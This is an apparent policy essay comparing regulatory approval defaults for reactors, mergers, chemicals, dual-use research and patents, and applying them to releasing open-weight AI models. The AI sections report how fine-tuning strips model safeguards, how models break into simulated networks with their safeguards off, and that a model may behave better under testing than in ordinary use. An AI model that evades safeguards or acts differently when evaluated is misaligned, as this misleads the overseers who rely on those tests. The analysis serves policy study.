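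In 1983 Suffolk County concluded that that part of Long Island could not be evacuated safely, and refused to take part in any plan. Governor Mario Cuomo supported the county. Neither had authority over reactor safety, but the NRC's rule depended on their help, so their refusal kept the plant from opening. In 1985 the NRC let the company test the reactor at up to 5 percent of its power. In 1987 it changed the rule so that it could assume local officials would do their best in a real emergency, and in April 1989 it granted a full operating licence.

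The company had by then agreed with the state to close Shoreham and sell it to a public authority for one dollar, in return for higher electricity rates. The plant had cost roughly $6 billion, and customers paid for much of it through their bills. It never ran commercially, but the brief tests had made the reactor radioactive, and dismantling it cost nearly $200 million more.

Shoreham is a good argument for settling emergency planning before construction, as the combined licence does. The NRC adopted that route in the same month it licensed Shoreham. The case is weaker evidence that the NRC itself blocks reactors, because by the end the agency was trying to let Shoreham open. A licence removes the legal ban, but the owner must still want the plant and be able to pay for it. Dow, the chemical company behind Long Mott, has its construction permit but has not yet decided whether to build.

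### How much of the cost is regulation?

The NRC must recover nearly all its budget through fees on the industry. *Fee Schedules; Fee Recovery for Fiscal Year 2026* (NRC, 2026) sets the normal rate for a review at $337 per staff hour. Developers of advanced reactors pay $154 because the ADVANCE Act cut their rate. Preparing an application usually costs far more than these fees. NuScale, which designed a small reactor, said it spent over $500 million and two million hours of labour on the information for its application. The NRC's technical review then took about three and a half years.

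The executive order accuses the NRC of prolonging reviews to maximise its fees, but the budget rules make this motive doubtful. The agency collects whatever its service fees don't cover through annual charges on existing plants, so billing an applicant for more hours mainly reduces what other companies pay. The same rules mean that the NRC loses little by being slow.

The larger dispute is over construction costs. American reactors became several times more expensive between the late 1960s and the 1980s, even after adjusting for inflation, while regulators kept adding requirements, often to half-built plants. The physicist Bernard Cohen argued in *The Nuclear Energy Option* (1990) that stricter rules had quadrupled the cost of a plant. Charles Komanoff, a critic of nuclear power, had also found in *Power Plant Cost Escalation* (1981) that safety rules were a main cause of rising costs, but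 he thought regulators were responding to real hazards they discovered as more reactors opened. If he was right, the early plants were cheap partly because they lacked needed protection.

*Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction Call for a New Approach to Engineering Design* (Eash-Gates, Klemun et al., 2020) breaks down the rise in construction costs. More than half of the increase from 1976 to 1987 came from "soft" costs such as supervising workers. The cost of the containment building more than doubled between 1976 and 2017, and safety rules explained only part of that. Even this breakdown cannot isolate the exact share due to regulation, because the accounts record a crew waiting for an inspector much as they record a badly managed crew.

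Comparisons between countries offer limited evidence on whether licensing drives up costs. *Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors* (Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus, 2016) found that costs rose much more slowly in several other countries than in the United States, and fell in South Korea, which built the same few designs repeatedly. Critics replied that the study left out interest and so missed much of the cost of delay. Still, the Korean record suggests that a country can require a licence for every reactor without each one costing more than the last. Vogtle, in the United States, also suggests that obtaining a licence is not always the main problem. Its two new reactors finished about seven years late and cost more than twice the original estimate, and most of the delay and extra cost arose after the NRC had issued the licences.

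### What a deadline does when the default is refusal

The 2025 order requires the NRC to set a fixed deadline of at most 18 months for a final decision on a new reactor, and says that fee caps should enforce it. The NRC has created the caps first and left the deadlines to a later rule. For reviews that began on or after October 1, 2026, it sets a maximum fee in advance. If a review exceeds that maximum through no fault of the applicant, the NRC must finish it without charging anyone in the industry for the extra hours.

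The NRC was already working to shorter schedules. TerraPower received its construction permit for a sodium-cooled reactor in Wyoming in March 2026, about 22 months after the review began. Clinch River followed in September and Long Mott in November, on an 18-month schedule. In 2020 the standard schedule for an application like Oklo's was 36 months, but that covered a full combined licence. A construction permit leaves much of the detail for later, so reviews have sped up by less than these figures suggest.

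An applicant does not get a reactor license just because the NRC misses its deadline, whereas the sponsor of a drug trial may begin after 30 days. If the NRC runs out of time, it can approve the reactor despite its doubts, refuse for lack of information as it did with Oklo, or keep working and absorb the cost. Some commenters on the fee limits feared that staff would avoid work that might exceed them, or that applicants would delay. The NRC disagreed and said the limits would lead staff to find the important safety issues sooner.

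Much will depend on when the clock for the fee limits starts and who can stop it. It starts only when the NRC accepts a complete application, so a cautious reviewer can delay the start by finding the application incomplete, much as Frances Kelsey did with thalidomide. The NRC can also raise the limit for "applicant failure", but only if a diligent company could have avoided the problem, the NRC did not cause it, and it adds substantially to the time or work. These definitions help good applicants, but they also give applicants and the NRC something new to dispute.

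Reviewers now have several reasons to approve applications. The order requires rules under which a "reasonably diligent applicant" can succeed in the time allowed, and it sets a goal of quadrupling American nuclear capacity by 2050. The President dismissed one of the commissioners in June 2025. The NRC expected to have about 121 fewer staff working directly on its main tasks in fiscal year 2026 than the year before, mostly because of resignations. GAO's *Nuclear Power*, a report by Congress's auditors, says the agency also expects many more applications. Safety problems turned up more often in drugs that the FDA had approved just before a deadline, but nobody has comparable evidence for reactors.

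The NRC is also slightly loosening the default rule that a reactor can't be built or run without its approval. In July 2026 it proposed letting companies start building the parts of a plant that don't matter for safety as soon as it accepts their application, according to Nuclear News' *A closer look at the NRC's reactor licensing revamp* (2026). This would work like a general permit. Another new rule lets companies rely on safety work the Energy Department or the military has already done on a demonstration reactor.

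All three of the 2026 projects still need operating licences, so the NRC will examine each plant again before it runs. By then the owners may have spent billions, which is what the unions worried about in 1961. It will also take a long time to learn from experience whether the faster reviews are good enough. A reactor that exactly meets the NRC's benchmark has about a 99.6 percent chance of running for 40 years without core damage. If a hurried review approved a reactor ten times as likely to suffer core damage, that reactor would still have about a 96 percent chance.

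## What do merger, chemical and research-publication reviews add?

A finished reactor cannot run until the Nuclear Regulatory Commission approves it, no matter how late the agency is. But two companies that want to merge can usually complete the deal once a waiting period ends, unless the government has won a court order against them by then.

### Mergers: a waiting period, then a court

Until the 1970s, companies could merge before officials had properly examined the deal. An agency that objected had to sue after the merger, and customers might pay higher prices while the case went on. The *Hart-Scott-Rodino Annual Report for Fiscal Year 2025*, from the Federal Trade Commission and the Department of Justice, says courts often would not break up a completed merger even if the agency proved it unlawful. The Hart-Scott-Rodino Act of 1976 therefore requires companies to report most large deals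 to both agencies in advance. In 2025 the basic reporting threshold was $126.4 million.

The companies then wait 30 days, or 15 for a cash tender offer or a bankruptcy sale. One of the two agencies takes the case. It can end the wait early, let it run out, or issue a "second request" for documents and data. After a second request, the companies can't close the deal until they have "substantially complied", which can take months, and they usually have to wait another 30 days after that. If the agency still objects, it has to ask a federal court for an injunction. According to the FTC, the companies can close the deal unless a court order stops it.

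Companies can give the agency more time than these deadlines allow. They can withdraw their filing once and refile within two business days, which gives the agency another 30 days and might avoid a second request, according to Chambers' *Merger Control 2025* (2025). They can also agree to extend the later period. Companies presumably accept the delay because an agency that runs out of time may sue as a precaution.

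Very few deals reach a court. Companies reported 2,006 deals in fiscal year 2025, and the agencies sent second requests in 41 cases, or 2.1 percent of the deals where they could have. Over ten years that share has stayed between 1.6 and 3 percent. Second requests were far more common for the biggest deals, with 4 of the 19 worth over $10 billion receiving one.

The agencies acted against 18 mergers that year, including two that the companies had not reported under the Act. They sued over five and announced five other cases together with settlements. The companies restructured four deals and abandoned four. That is roughly one challenge for every 125 reported deals, though some of the challenged deals may have been reported the year before. In fiscal year 2024 the agencies took 32 actions and companies reported 2,031 deals, according to the FTC.

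These figures exclude the mergers that lawyers talked their clients out of, and they don't measure how many harmful mergers the agencies missed. But they show that an agency's objection can stop a deal without a court order. A company that has to keep its financing in place through a year of litigation may prefer to abandon the deal.

Whether the FTC can persuade a judge still matters. In August 2025 it sued to stop Edwards Lifesciences from buying JenaValve, its only rival testing a certain type of heart valve in clinical trials. The court blocked the purchase and the companies dropped it. The FTC lost its case against GTCR, an investment firm that wanted to combine the two largest makers of some medical-device coatings, but the lawsuit had already led GTCR to agree to sell part of its coatings business.

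Companies that ignore the waiting period risk fines of up to $53,088 a day. In fiscal year 2025 the agencies received 31 late filings for completed deals and brought three penalty cases. In one, three oil companies agreed to pay $5.6 million because the buyers had begun running parts of the target's business before the deal closed.

A reviewer with 30 days depends heavily on what the companies file at the start. In February 2025 the agencies introduced a form that asked for more about the deal and the markets involved. A federal court struck it down a year later, so the agencies went back to an almost 50-year-old form, which they consider inadequate for modern mergers.

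### New chemicals: Congress reverses the default

New chemicals had a similar default for 40 years. Under the Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976, a manufacturer had to notify the EPA and wait 90 days. It could then start production unless the EPA had found an unreasonable risk and acted on it. *What the New TSCA Has Accomplished* points out that the manufacturer did not have to run any new safety tests first. The EPA often judged a chemical by comparing its structure with those of better-known chemicals.

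The EPA had less power to get information than a merger reviewer, who can hold up a deal until the companies produce their documents. The EPA could order tests, but it generally needed some reason for concern first, which was hard to find without tests.

According to EPA's *Statistics for the New Chemicals Program under TSCA*, the agency issued formal risk determinations for only about 20 percent of new chemicals before 2016. It dropped the rest from review and let them go to market. Staff may have looked at a dropped chemical and seen no problem, but they did not have to publish a conclusion, so outsiders couldn't tell whether they had. EPA's *Summary of Accomplishments* reports that about 10 percent of the 32,000 notices received by September 2004 ended in restrictions, further testing or withdrawal under threat of regulation.

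Congress reversed the default in 2016, so a manufacturer now cannot start production until the EPA has decided whether the chemical poses an unreasonable risk and has taken any action that decision requires. The Environmental Defense Fund (2017), an environmental group, explains that the EPA must also impose conditions if it knows too little to evaluate a chemical.

The EPA applied the new rule to the 334 chemicals already under review and restarted their reviews. By January 2017 about 600 chemicals were waiting, according to *EPA Confirms It Will Regulate Most New Chemicals*. The agency reduced the queue that year, but reviews stayed slow. GAO's *EPA Chemical Reviews* (2023) found that from 2017 to 2022 the EPA typically finished fewer than 10 percent of its new-chemical reviews within 90 days. In 2018, 89 percent took more than 180 days. One in ten of the notices that arrived in 2018 was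 still under review in May 2022.

EPA officials told GAO that they had not really missed the deadline, because manufacturers had agreed to "voluntary suspensions" of the 90-day review period in almost all cases. These suspensions are not entirely voluntary, because a manufacturer that refuses may get a restrictive order based on an incomplete file. The officials blamed the delays mainly on a shortage of staff. The number of formal decisions they had to make had increased about fivefold, and in June 2022 the division that reviews new chemicals had only two specialists in human health risks. They also said that manufacturers often sent information late, so EPA had to redo the risk assessment.

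The stricter default has led to many more restrictions but hardly any bans. Between June 2016 and April 2025, the EPA allowed 777 new chemicals or new uses without restrictions and 1,001 with restrictions. It kept only 23 off the market, either outright or until the manufacturer supplied more information. Manufacturers withdrew another 466 notices, but the totals don't include their reasons.

A federal court later cancelled nine of the 23 orders. Those nine were against Inhance, a company that had treated plastic containers in much the same way for decades. The court ruled that the EPA could not regulate this treatment as a new use. A strict rule for new products therefore creates disputes over what counts as new.

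The share of chemicals that the EPA restricts has also varied widely under the same statute. The agency restricted 271 chemicals and cleared 80 in fiscal year 2017, restricted 79 and cleared 267 in 2019, and restricted 132 and cleared 40 in 2024. Much of this variation came from a change in method. For a time, the EPA often cleared a chemical for the manufacturer's intended use and wrote a separate rule for other uses, but it ended this practice in 2021.

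Restrictions work only if they cover the right activity. In 2009, under the old default, the EPA let DuPont make GenX, a substitute for an older nonstick chemical, on condition that it captured nearly all the emissions from production. Scientists later found GenX in North Carolina's Cape Fear River, a source of drinking water. Chemours, which had taken over the plant, said the chemical was also a by-product of another process there, which the order did not cover.

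Delay has its own risks, because a new chemical may be safer than the one it would replace. The EPA's public list of existing substances includes about 86,000 chemicals, and the agency has never evaluated most of them for serious risks. For GAO's *New Chemicals Program* (2025), auditors interviewed 19 manufacturers. Sixteen complained of delays, and six said the process favoured existing chemicals over new ones. The sample is too small to represent the industry, and the auditors did not check every claim. An environmental group had told them earlier that manufacturers could speed up reviews by sending complete information at the start, and that speed was the wrong measure of a safety review.

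The EPA still had a backlog in 2026. The law firm Beveridge & Diamond's *TSCA Mid-Year Update* (2026) puts it at 571 on June 1, only 13 fewer than in January. Committees in both houses of Congress drafted changes to the law, but Bergeson's *Continuing Resolution Extends EPA’s TSCA Fee Authority* (2026) reports that Congress postponed them as the midterm elections approached and extended only the EPA's power to charge fees, until December 11. The 2016 default therefore remains in force.

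Reversing the default shifted the burden of agency delay from the public to manufacturers. A permissive default is less of a weakness in merger review, because reviewers can require the companies to produce evidence and pause the deadline until they do. Under the old chemical law, the EPA also had a permissive default, but it often had no evidence.

### The H5N1 papers

Nobody can withdraw a scientific result once other people have copied it, whereas a merger can sometimes be undone at great expense, and the EPA can restrict a chemical after production starts.

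In 2011 two teams funded by the US National Institutes of Health submitted papers on the H5N1 bird flu virus, one led by Ron Fouchier of Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam to *Science* and the other by Yoshihiro Kawaoka of the University of Wisconsin to *Nature*. Both papers described versions of the virus that could spread through the air between mammals. H5N1 rarely infected people, but it had killed more than half of those known to have caught it. Supporters of publication thought the results would help health officials recognise dangerous changes in wild viruses. Opponents feared that someone would repeat the work maliciously or with poor safety precautions.

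The US government asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a panel of outside experts, for advice. In December 2011 the board recommended publishing the general conclusions without the details that would let others repeat the experiments. The board had no power to require this, and a government order would have raised a serious constitutional question about free speech. The journals voluntarily held the papers back and were willing to consider cuts if the government found a way to give the missing details to scientists who needed them, but officials never produced a workable system.

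In January 2012, 39 flu researchers, including Fouchier and Kawaoka, announced a 60-day pause in this kind of research, which they later extended to about a year. The pause applied to new experiments, so it did not settle what to do with existing results. Fouchier had described his results at a conference in Malta in September 2011, and reviewers had copies of both papers.

In February the World Health Organization convened a group, mostly flu experts, who favoured publishing both papers in full after a delay. In March the American board reviewed revised versions and heard new evidence about the risks and benefits. It now supported full publication, unanimously for Kawaoka's paper and by 12 to 6 for Fouchier's. The board said the revised papers did not appear to contain information that would immediately enable misuse. Michael Osterholm, who had voted against publishing Fouchier's paper,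 complained that officials had arranged the board's meeting to produce that result.

The Dutch government had a stronger power. It told Fouchier that sending his revised paper to *Science* was an export of sensitive technology that needed a licence. European rules exempted basic scientific research, and Fouchier thought his work qualified. He threatened to send the paper without a licence, then applied for one under protest, and the government granted it in late April. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May and *Science* published Fouchier's in June. A Dutch court ruled in 2013 that the government had been right to require a licence. An appeals court set that ruling aside in 2015 without deciding whether he had needed one.

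The same paper therefore went through advisory review in the United States and prohibitive review in the Netherlands, and both ended in publication. The American advice worked much like a hold for several months because the journals and authors cooperated, but any one journal or author could have ended the delay at any time.

The board could reverse itself only because it had first advised against publishing the details. If it had approved them in December and changed its mind in March, its new advice would have been useless. This is a good reason to allow a short delay when reviewers are unsure, but not an indefinite one, since other scientists could not check or use the results during the delay.

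The board also reviewed the papers late, after the work was finished and several people knew how to repeat it. In March 2012 the US government told its agencies to look for such dangers in research they were already funding and in new proposals, while they could still change an experiment or decline to fund it.

### Patent secrecy orders

The US government has stronger powers over inventions described in patent applications. Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, defence agencies can inspect applications that might affect national security. If an agency concludes that publishing one would harm national security, the Patent Office must order the inventor to keep the invention secret and must withhold the patent. An inventor who knowingly disobeys can go to prison for up to two years.

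In peacetime, an order lasts at most a year unless the agency finds that the national interest still requires it, so the default is disclosure. In practice, agencies renew most orders. The Federation of American Scientists, a research group that obtains the figures from the Patent Office, reported 5,135 orders in force at the end of fiscal year 2010 and about 6,000 at the end of 2022. The office gets around 600,000 applications a year and typically issues between 50 and 150 new orders, so it rarely uses the power, but the orders accumulate.

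Inventors can appeal to the Secretary of Commerce and claim compensation for their losses. Outsiders have a much harder time challenging an order because they can't read the invention and often don't know that the order exists. The published totals don't show whether any of the 6,000 inventions are obsolete or have become public knowledge in another country.

One mistaken secrecy order became public in 1978. George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee, had received it after applying for a patent on an encryption device. The university protested, and the government withdrew the order within a few months. An inventor working alone, without a university to argue for him, might have obeyed it.

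The Act is also meant to stop an invention from leaving the country before the government has reviewed it. An inventor who files in the United States must normally wait six months before applying for a patent abroad, or get a licence to do so sooner. If the government does nothing in that time, the inventor may file abroad.

Secrecy orders work best when very few people have the information and they all need something from the government. An inventor who wants a patent has to show the invention to the Patent Office, which gives officials a chance to act before publication. The Act provides no review if the inventor puts the design online without seeking a patent, though export controls or classification rules may still apply.

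## Does it matter that released model weights cannot be recalled?

A developer that publishes a model's weights loses most of its ways to correct a mistake. A delay before publication is therefore more valuable than the same delay for a product that can be withdrawn, at least if the delay produces new evidence. How much more valuable depends on how good the tests are and whether another developer will soon publish a similar model.

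### What the developer gives up

Once a model's weights are public, its developer permanently loses the ability to monitor, patch or withdraw it, according to *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July 2026 analysis by the UK government's AI Security Institute.

The developer can still take down its own copy and ask hosting sites to do the same. Casper and colleagues note that this can make a model much harder to get, but no reliable method stops people from using and sharing the copies they already have. The developer can also publish a corrected version, but nobody has to switch to it, and anyone who wants to exploit a weakness in the old version has a good reason to keep it.

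A developer can't monitor how people use downloaded copies of its model. If someone plans a cyberattack with one, the developer never sees the requests, so it can't stop the attack and may never learn that its evaluation was wrong. The FDA, by contrast, receives reports of side effects after it approves a drug.

Users can also remove the safeguards, and attempts to prevent this have had limited success. Casper and colleagues found that inventors of tamper-resistant training methods often report that their models withstand hostile training on thousands of examples, but when other researchers attacked such models, the best defences lasted only several hundred training steps. People have shared thousands of text models altered to disable the safeguards. Modified open-weight image generators have become the most common tools for making synthetic sexual abuse images of children.

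A more promising defence is to remove dangerous material from the training data so the model never learns it. In some experiments this greatly reduced models' knowledge of biological weapons, and the effect survived thousands of steps of further training. One filter needed less than 1 percent of the computing power used to train the model, although it also removed many harmless documents. But a similar filter made little difference to gpt-oss, and a model trained without material on a subject can still answer questions about it if the user supplies a textbook. Filtering may also work badly for hacking, because attackers and defenders need much the same knowledge. Even if a safeguard survives thousands of steps of further training, running that many steps might take an attacker only minutes and cost tens of dollars. An evaluator should therefore assume somebody will remove the safeguards.

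Keeping the weights private does not make every mistake reversible. NVIDIA's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* argues that closed models can be breached or misused, or can fail in ways outsiders cannot detect. NVIDIA has an interest in wide use of both open and closed models because it sells the chips that run them, but it is right that stolen weights cannot be recalled either. Withdrawing a closed model also doesn't undo the harm it has already done.

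Irreversibility also protects users because, as AISI points out, the provider of an open-weight model cannot change or retire the copies they depend on. Users of a hosted model can lose it suddenly, as happened when Anthropic's models were suspended in June 2026.

### Why waiting can be worth something

The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher explained the value of waiting in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974). They considered whether to develop a natural area when nobody yet knows how much it will be worth if left wild. An owner who waits can still build later, but one who builds now cannot restore the wilderness after learning that it was worth more than the development.

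A simple comparison of the expected benefits of building and preserving ignores the fact that building can't be undone, so it makes building now look better than it is. Arrow and Fisher showed that this holds even for an owner who doesn't mind risk. Their argument still allows some irreversible projects, because the other benefits may outweigh the lost chance to use later information. This reason for waiting disappears if no new information will arrive.

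The delay over the H5N1 papers had this kind of value, because new evidence arrived while the journals were still waiting.

### A worked example

This example uses invented numbers, and nobody knows the true ones. Suppose developers want to publish 10,000 models, of which 200 (2 percent) are dangerous. A test flags 160 of the dangerous models (80 percent) and 980 of the safe ones (10 percent). Only about 14 percent of the 1,140 adverse findings therefore concern a dangerous model. The rest are false alarms, which outnumber the correct findings because safe models are so much more common.

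Suppose also that publishing a dangerous model does 1,000 units of harm and that barring a safe one forfeits 100 units of benefit. If the regulator lets developers release all the flagged models, the 160 dangerous ones do 160,000 units of harm, or about 140 per flagged model. If it bars them all, the public loses 98,000 units of benefit from the 980 safe ones, or about 86 per flagged model. An adverse finding that is wrong six times out of seven can therefore justify a bar if the possible harm is large enough.

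The regulator could also hold the flagged models for a second, independent test. This test catches 90 percent of the dangerous models and wrongly fails 10 percent of the safe ones. The delay costs 5 for each safe model. The regulator then bars the models that fail again and releases the rest. Sixteen dangerous models get through, which costs 16,000. The regulator wrongly bars 98 safe models, which costs 9,800, and the delay costs 4,900. The total is 30,700, or about 27 per flagged model.

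If the developer could recall a dangerous model, and doing so cut the harm from 1,000 to 100, the loss per flagged model would be 14.0 with release and 14.3 with a hold. Nearly all the advantage of the hold in this example therefore comes from the weights being impossible to recall.

| Expected loss per model | Release | Bar | Hold for a second test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adverse finding, no recall | 140 | 86 | 27 |
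| Adverse finding, recall possible | 14.0 | 86 | 14.3 |
| No adverse finding, no recall | 4.5 | 99.5 | 9.5 |

The last row shows that irreversibility alone is not enough to justify waiting. Of the 8,860 models that pass the first test, only 40 are dangerous. If one of the 8,860 failed the second test, the chance that it was dangerous would still be only about 4 percent, and the expected loss from releasing it would be lower than from barring it (39 against 96). The regulator would release the model whatever the second test found, so waiting for the result would have no benefit.

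A hold after an adverse finding remains the best choice under fairly large changes in the numbers. If only one number changes, a hold is still best when between about 0.2 and 9.6 percent of all models are dangerous, or when a dangerous model does between about 102 and 5,200 units of harm. Above 5,200 units, it is better to bar a model after the first adverse finding, because the second test still misses one dangerous model in ten. Somebody who thinks a dangerous model could kill millions of people can therefore reasonably prefer a prohibition, while somebody who expects only modest harm can reasonably prefer to release the model.

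The result of the example depends more on what happens during the hold. If the second test has the same blind spots as the first, it may just repeat the first result. The regulator would then bar all the flagged models after a pointless delay, at a loss of about 90 units each. A long hold can also be worse than barring the models at the start, if the delay reduces the value of a safe model by more than about 74 of its 100 units.

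### How good are the tests?

In practice, most open-weight models don't get a test as good as the first one in the example. *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches*, a RAND paper by Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), reviewed 37 families of open-weight models released between the start of 2025 and April 2026. Only one family met all four of the review's criteria, and most met none. The developers of the other models therefore had less evidence that their models were safe, though this does not show that the models were dangerous.

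If the first test in the example catches only 40 percent of the dangerous models instead of 80, a flagged model has a 7.5 percent chance of being dangerous. Releasing it would then be better than barring it (75 against 92), although holding it would still be better than either. Models that pass would also be about three times as likely to be dangerous as with the stronger test, and developers would publish them without anyone having a reason to object.

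OpenAI's pre-release tests of gpt-oss-120b were much closer to what the example requires. To imitate a capable attacker, the company used its own advanced training tools to make the model more dangerous in biology, chemistry and hacking. An internal safety group concluded that even after this training, the model did not reach the company's "High" level of risk in any of these areas. When Casper and colleagues wrote their paper, they knew of no other leading open-weight model whose developer had reported such tests before release. Thinking Machines has since done so for its Inkling models.

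OpenAI is not an independent judge of its own product, so such tests are of little use as the second test in the example. Governments can provide an independent test quickly, at least for a single type of risk. Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3 as a service on July 16, 2026 and planned to release the weights by July 27. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) dates from between those two days. According to TechInformed, the testers gave the model access to the network, and it then completed the whole simulated attack in one of ten attempts. Moonshot later released the weights.

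Launching the service first gave testers a chance to find this out while the weights were still private. But they had only eleven days, and testers who can only use a service cannot freely alter the weights to see what the model would do without its safeguards. Testers would learn more during a hold if the developer also gave them the weights in confidence.

### How far behind are open models?

The best closed models give some warning of what open ones will soon be able to do. In July 2026, AISI estimated that open models were four to seven months behind closed ones on hacking, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. AISI compared models on 70 short tasks and on longer simulated attacks. GLM-5.2, an open model released in June 2026, did about as well on the short tasks as the best closed models from February. In a 32-step simulated attack that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours,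 it got about as far as a closed model from the previous November.

AISI considers the longer attacks weaker evidence because it had fewer of them. Its simulated networks also had no defenders. But AISI made no special effort to get the best performance out of the open models, so the true gap may be slightly smaller. Safeguards hardly interfered with the tests. CAISI judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model for hacking when it came out but was significantly weaker than the strongest closed American models.

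Later estimates of the gap between open-weight and closed models vary with the method and the ability being measured. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, compares GLM-5.3 with earlier closed models for the research group Epoch AI. Epoch AI found that the gap in general ability has averaged four months since January 2026. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the time between the release of each model's weights and the release of the first closed model that scored at least as well. The gap was 64 days for Kimi K3.1 Pro, released on November 4, and 175 days for Amazon's Ergo, released on December 1. These figures use closed models that the public could buy, and companies may have had better ones in private.

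During this gap, defenders can use the stronger closed models to find and fix weaknesses before anyone can download a model with similar abilities and no safeguards. This helps, but the gap may be too short for many defenders. Closed models have also improved very quickly. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that these two OpenAI models, with their cyber safeguards switched off and no human help, broke into the institute's hardest simulated network in every completed run. The slightly older GPT-5.6 Sol had never done so. If open models stay four to seven months behind, anyone might be able to download a model with this ability by about mid-2027. However, AISI warned in July that its estimate did not predict whether open models would match the recent jumps.

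A hold also causes a greater loss when models improve quickly. On December 3, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind by Raschka's measure, so after a hold of about a month it would have been noticeably more dated at release. Putting the loss from delay at 5 out of 100 seems plausible for a hold of a few weeks and rather low for one of several months.

### What if a rival publishes anyway?

The worked example assumed that a bar prevents all the harm, but a bar may prevent almost none if another developer publishes an equally dangerous model the next day. Barring the 1,140 flagged models forgoes 98,000 in benefits and averts at most 160,000 in harm. A permanent bar is therefore better than release only if it averts more than about 61 percent of the harm.

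A hold needs to prevent much less harm to be better than release, because the losses from delay and wrongly barred models are only 14,700. The second test catches dangerous models that would have done 144,000 in harm, so a hold is better if stopping those models prevents more than about 10 percent of that harm.

How much harm a bar on release would prevent depends partly on how soon a rival catches up. Raschka puts the best Chinese and American open-weight models about three months apart. If a dangerous model would do its harm evenly over two years, and a rival released an equally dangerous one after three months, blocking the first would prevent about 12 percent of the harm. That is far too little to justify a permanent bar, though just enough to justify a hold. The true share could be higher, because the harm may well be worst in the first months after a new ability becomes available, before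 people have repaired their systems.

The 61 percent figure is also too high if rivals can replace the benefits of a model as easily as its dangers. If a safe model were barred, people would then use the rival's model and lose much less than 100. If the rival replaced the same share of the benefits and the harm, a bar would still be better than release, though perhaps only slightly. But the company that could not publish would still lose its investment, and its country might lose influence. Hedlin worries about the loss of influence and points out that most of the capable open-weight models are already Chinese.

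OpenAI considered part of this problem when it compared gpt-oss with existing open models before release. That comparison is sensible for one company, but if every developer justifies its release by pointing to the others, all of them may publish models that none would have published first. A bar on release in one country may mostly change which company publishes, but an agreement between governments could allow a bar to prevent a larger share of the harm.

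### What a bar would cost

The example also treats the loss of a safe model as a known amount. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) describes a New Zealand broadcaster that builds speech models for the Māori language, and East African farmers who diagnose diseased cassava plants on a phone without an internet connection. Mozilla campaigns for openness, so it chose attractive examples. A bar on the most dangerous models probably wouldn't affect either use, because neither seems to need a model that can break into company networks.

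Some benefits do depend on access to very capable models. Safety researchers, including a team at AISI, need the weights to study what happens inside a model. Defenders may need them too. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that the hosting company Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during a breach that involved OpenAI. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, thinks systems that stop one attack can stop millions more. Papadatos, a critic quoted in the same article, calls this overstated because a hospital cannot change its tactics in a week, as a criminal gang can. Each may be right about some defenders, since a company with good engineers can use a new model the day it comes out, but a small hospital often has to wait for its suppliers.

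In 2024 NTIA concluded that there was too little evidence to say either that restrictions on open weights were justified or that they never would be. Since then an open-weight model has completed a simulated attack on a company network, so the evidence of danger is stronger. The evidence about how much harm a restriction would prevent is still mostly indirect.

### Would approval on the FDA's model work?

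The example makes review look simpler than it would be, because in the example the regulator knows what a model is, which ones are dangerous and how reliable the tests are. *An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) examines these assumptions. It defines approval regulation as a system in which a company has to test its product and the regulator uses the results to decide whether the company may go ahead. Because the company needs permission, it has a reason to run the tests the way the regulator wants.

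They give several reasons why this fits the most advanced AI models poorly. The first is that a drug is a particular molecule, whereas anyone can change a model by training it further or connecting it to other software. It is often unclear when the result is a new model that needs its own approval. With open weights, the people making these changes may be small groups or individuals with no compliance department and too little money or expertise for serious tests.

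Carpenter and Ezell also doubt that anyone can measure the risk well enough. Drug regulators have studied liver damage for decades and can estimate its probability from large trials. AI evaluators may be able to list a possible disaster but have no basis for giving it a probability, and nobody may have imagined some of the worst dangers. The stress tests that banks ran before the 2008 financial crisis did not include a severe enough fall in house prices. A model might also behave better during a test than in ordinary use.

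This is a serious objection to the worked example, which starts from a 2 percent chance of danger that no one can justify. The wide ranges in which a hold remains the best choice partly address it, but they still depend on someone being able to estimate how often the tests are wrong. Evaluators have made some progress since 2024 and can now, for instance, count how many steps of a simulated attack a model completes. But that count measures ability, not the probability that someone will use the model to attack a real hospital.

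Pre-market review would also be harder to enforce for AI models than for drugs. A drug company cannot easily hide a large clinical trial, and insurers usually won't pay for an unapproved drug. An AI laboratory could train a model without announcing it, or in a country with weaker rules, and the harm could spread across borders. Developing a model can be dangerous even if it is never released, because a thief could copy and use it, whereas a failed drug just sits on a shelf. Carpenter and Ezell add that even drug regulators struggle to get the tests they order. Five years after a group of new drugs was approved in 2008, companies had fulfilled only 26 of their 85 commitments to do follow-up studies on them.

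They nevertheless do not conclude that approval regulation cannot work for AI, partly because of how drug regulation developed. The American drug law of 1906 let the government act against drugs already on sale but did not require companies to get permission to sell new ones. The stricter system developed over decades, together with pharmacology and the statistics of clinical trials. AI evaluation could improve in a similar way, and regulators could learn what to measure under lighter rules, such as a duty to report test results, before they had the power to refuse a release.

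Some of the practical obstacles could also shrink. Training the most advanced models takes so much computing power that data-centre companies may be able to detect it, and the cost may limit development to a few large companies that a regulator could watch. Cheaper training methods would make developers harder to monitor. Strict rules in one country also do not always drive companies and governments towards weaker rules elsewhere. European drug regulation was once looser than American regulation, but it tightened over time, and many observers now think it is stricter.

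Carpenter and Ezell admit that under their gradual approach, regulators would learn partly from things going wrong, and that the worst harms from AI might be hard to recover from. American drug law also developed through disasters, but in 1937 FDA inspectors tracked down most of the poisonous sulfanilamide before anyone drank it.

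## What may authorities do now when an AI model fails an evaluation?

As of December 2026, no U.S. federal law specifies what must happen when an AI model does badly in an evaluation. Officials test models mostly with the developer's consent, and the developer can usually release the model whatever the results. In June 2026, however, the government used export controls to force two of Anthropic's models offline for more than two weeks. That worked because Anthropic controlled the servers that ran them.

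### Testing by agreement

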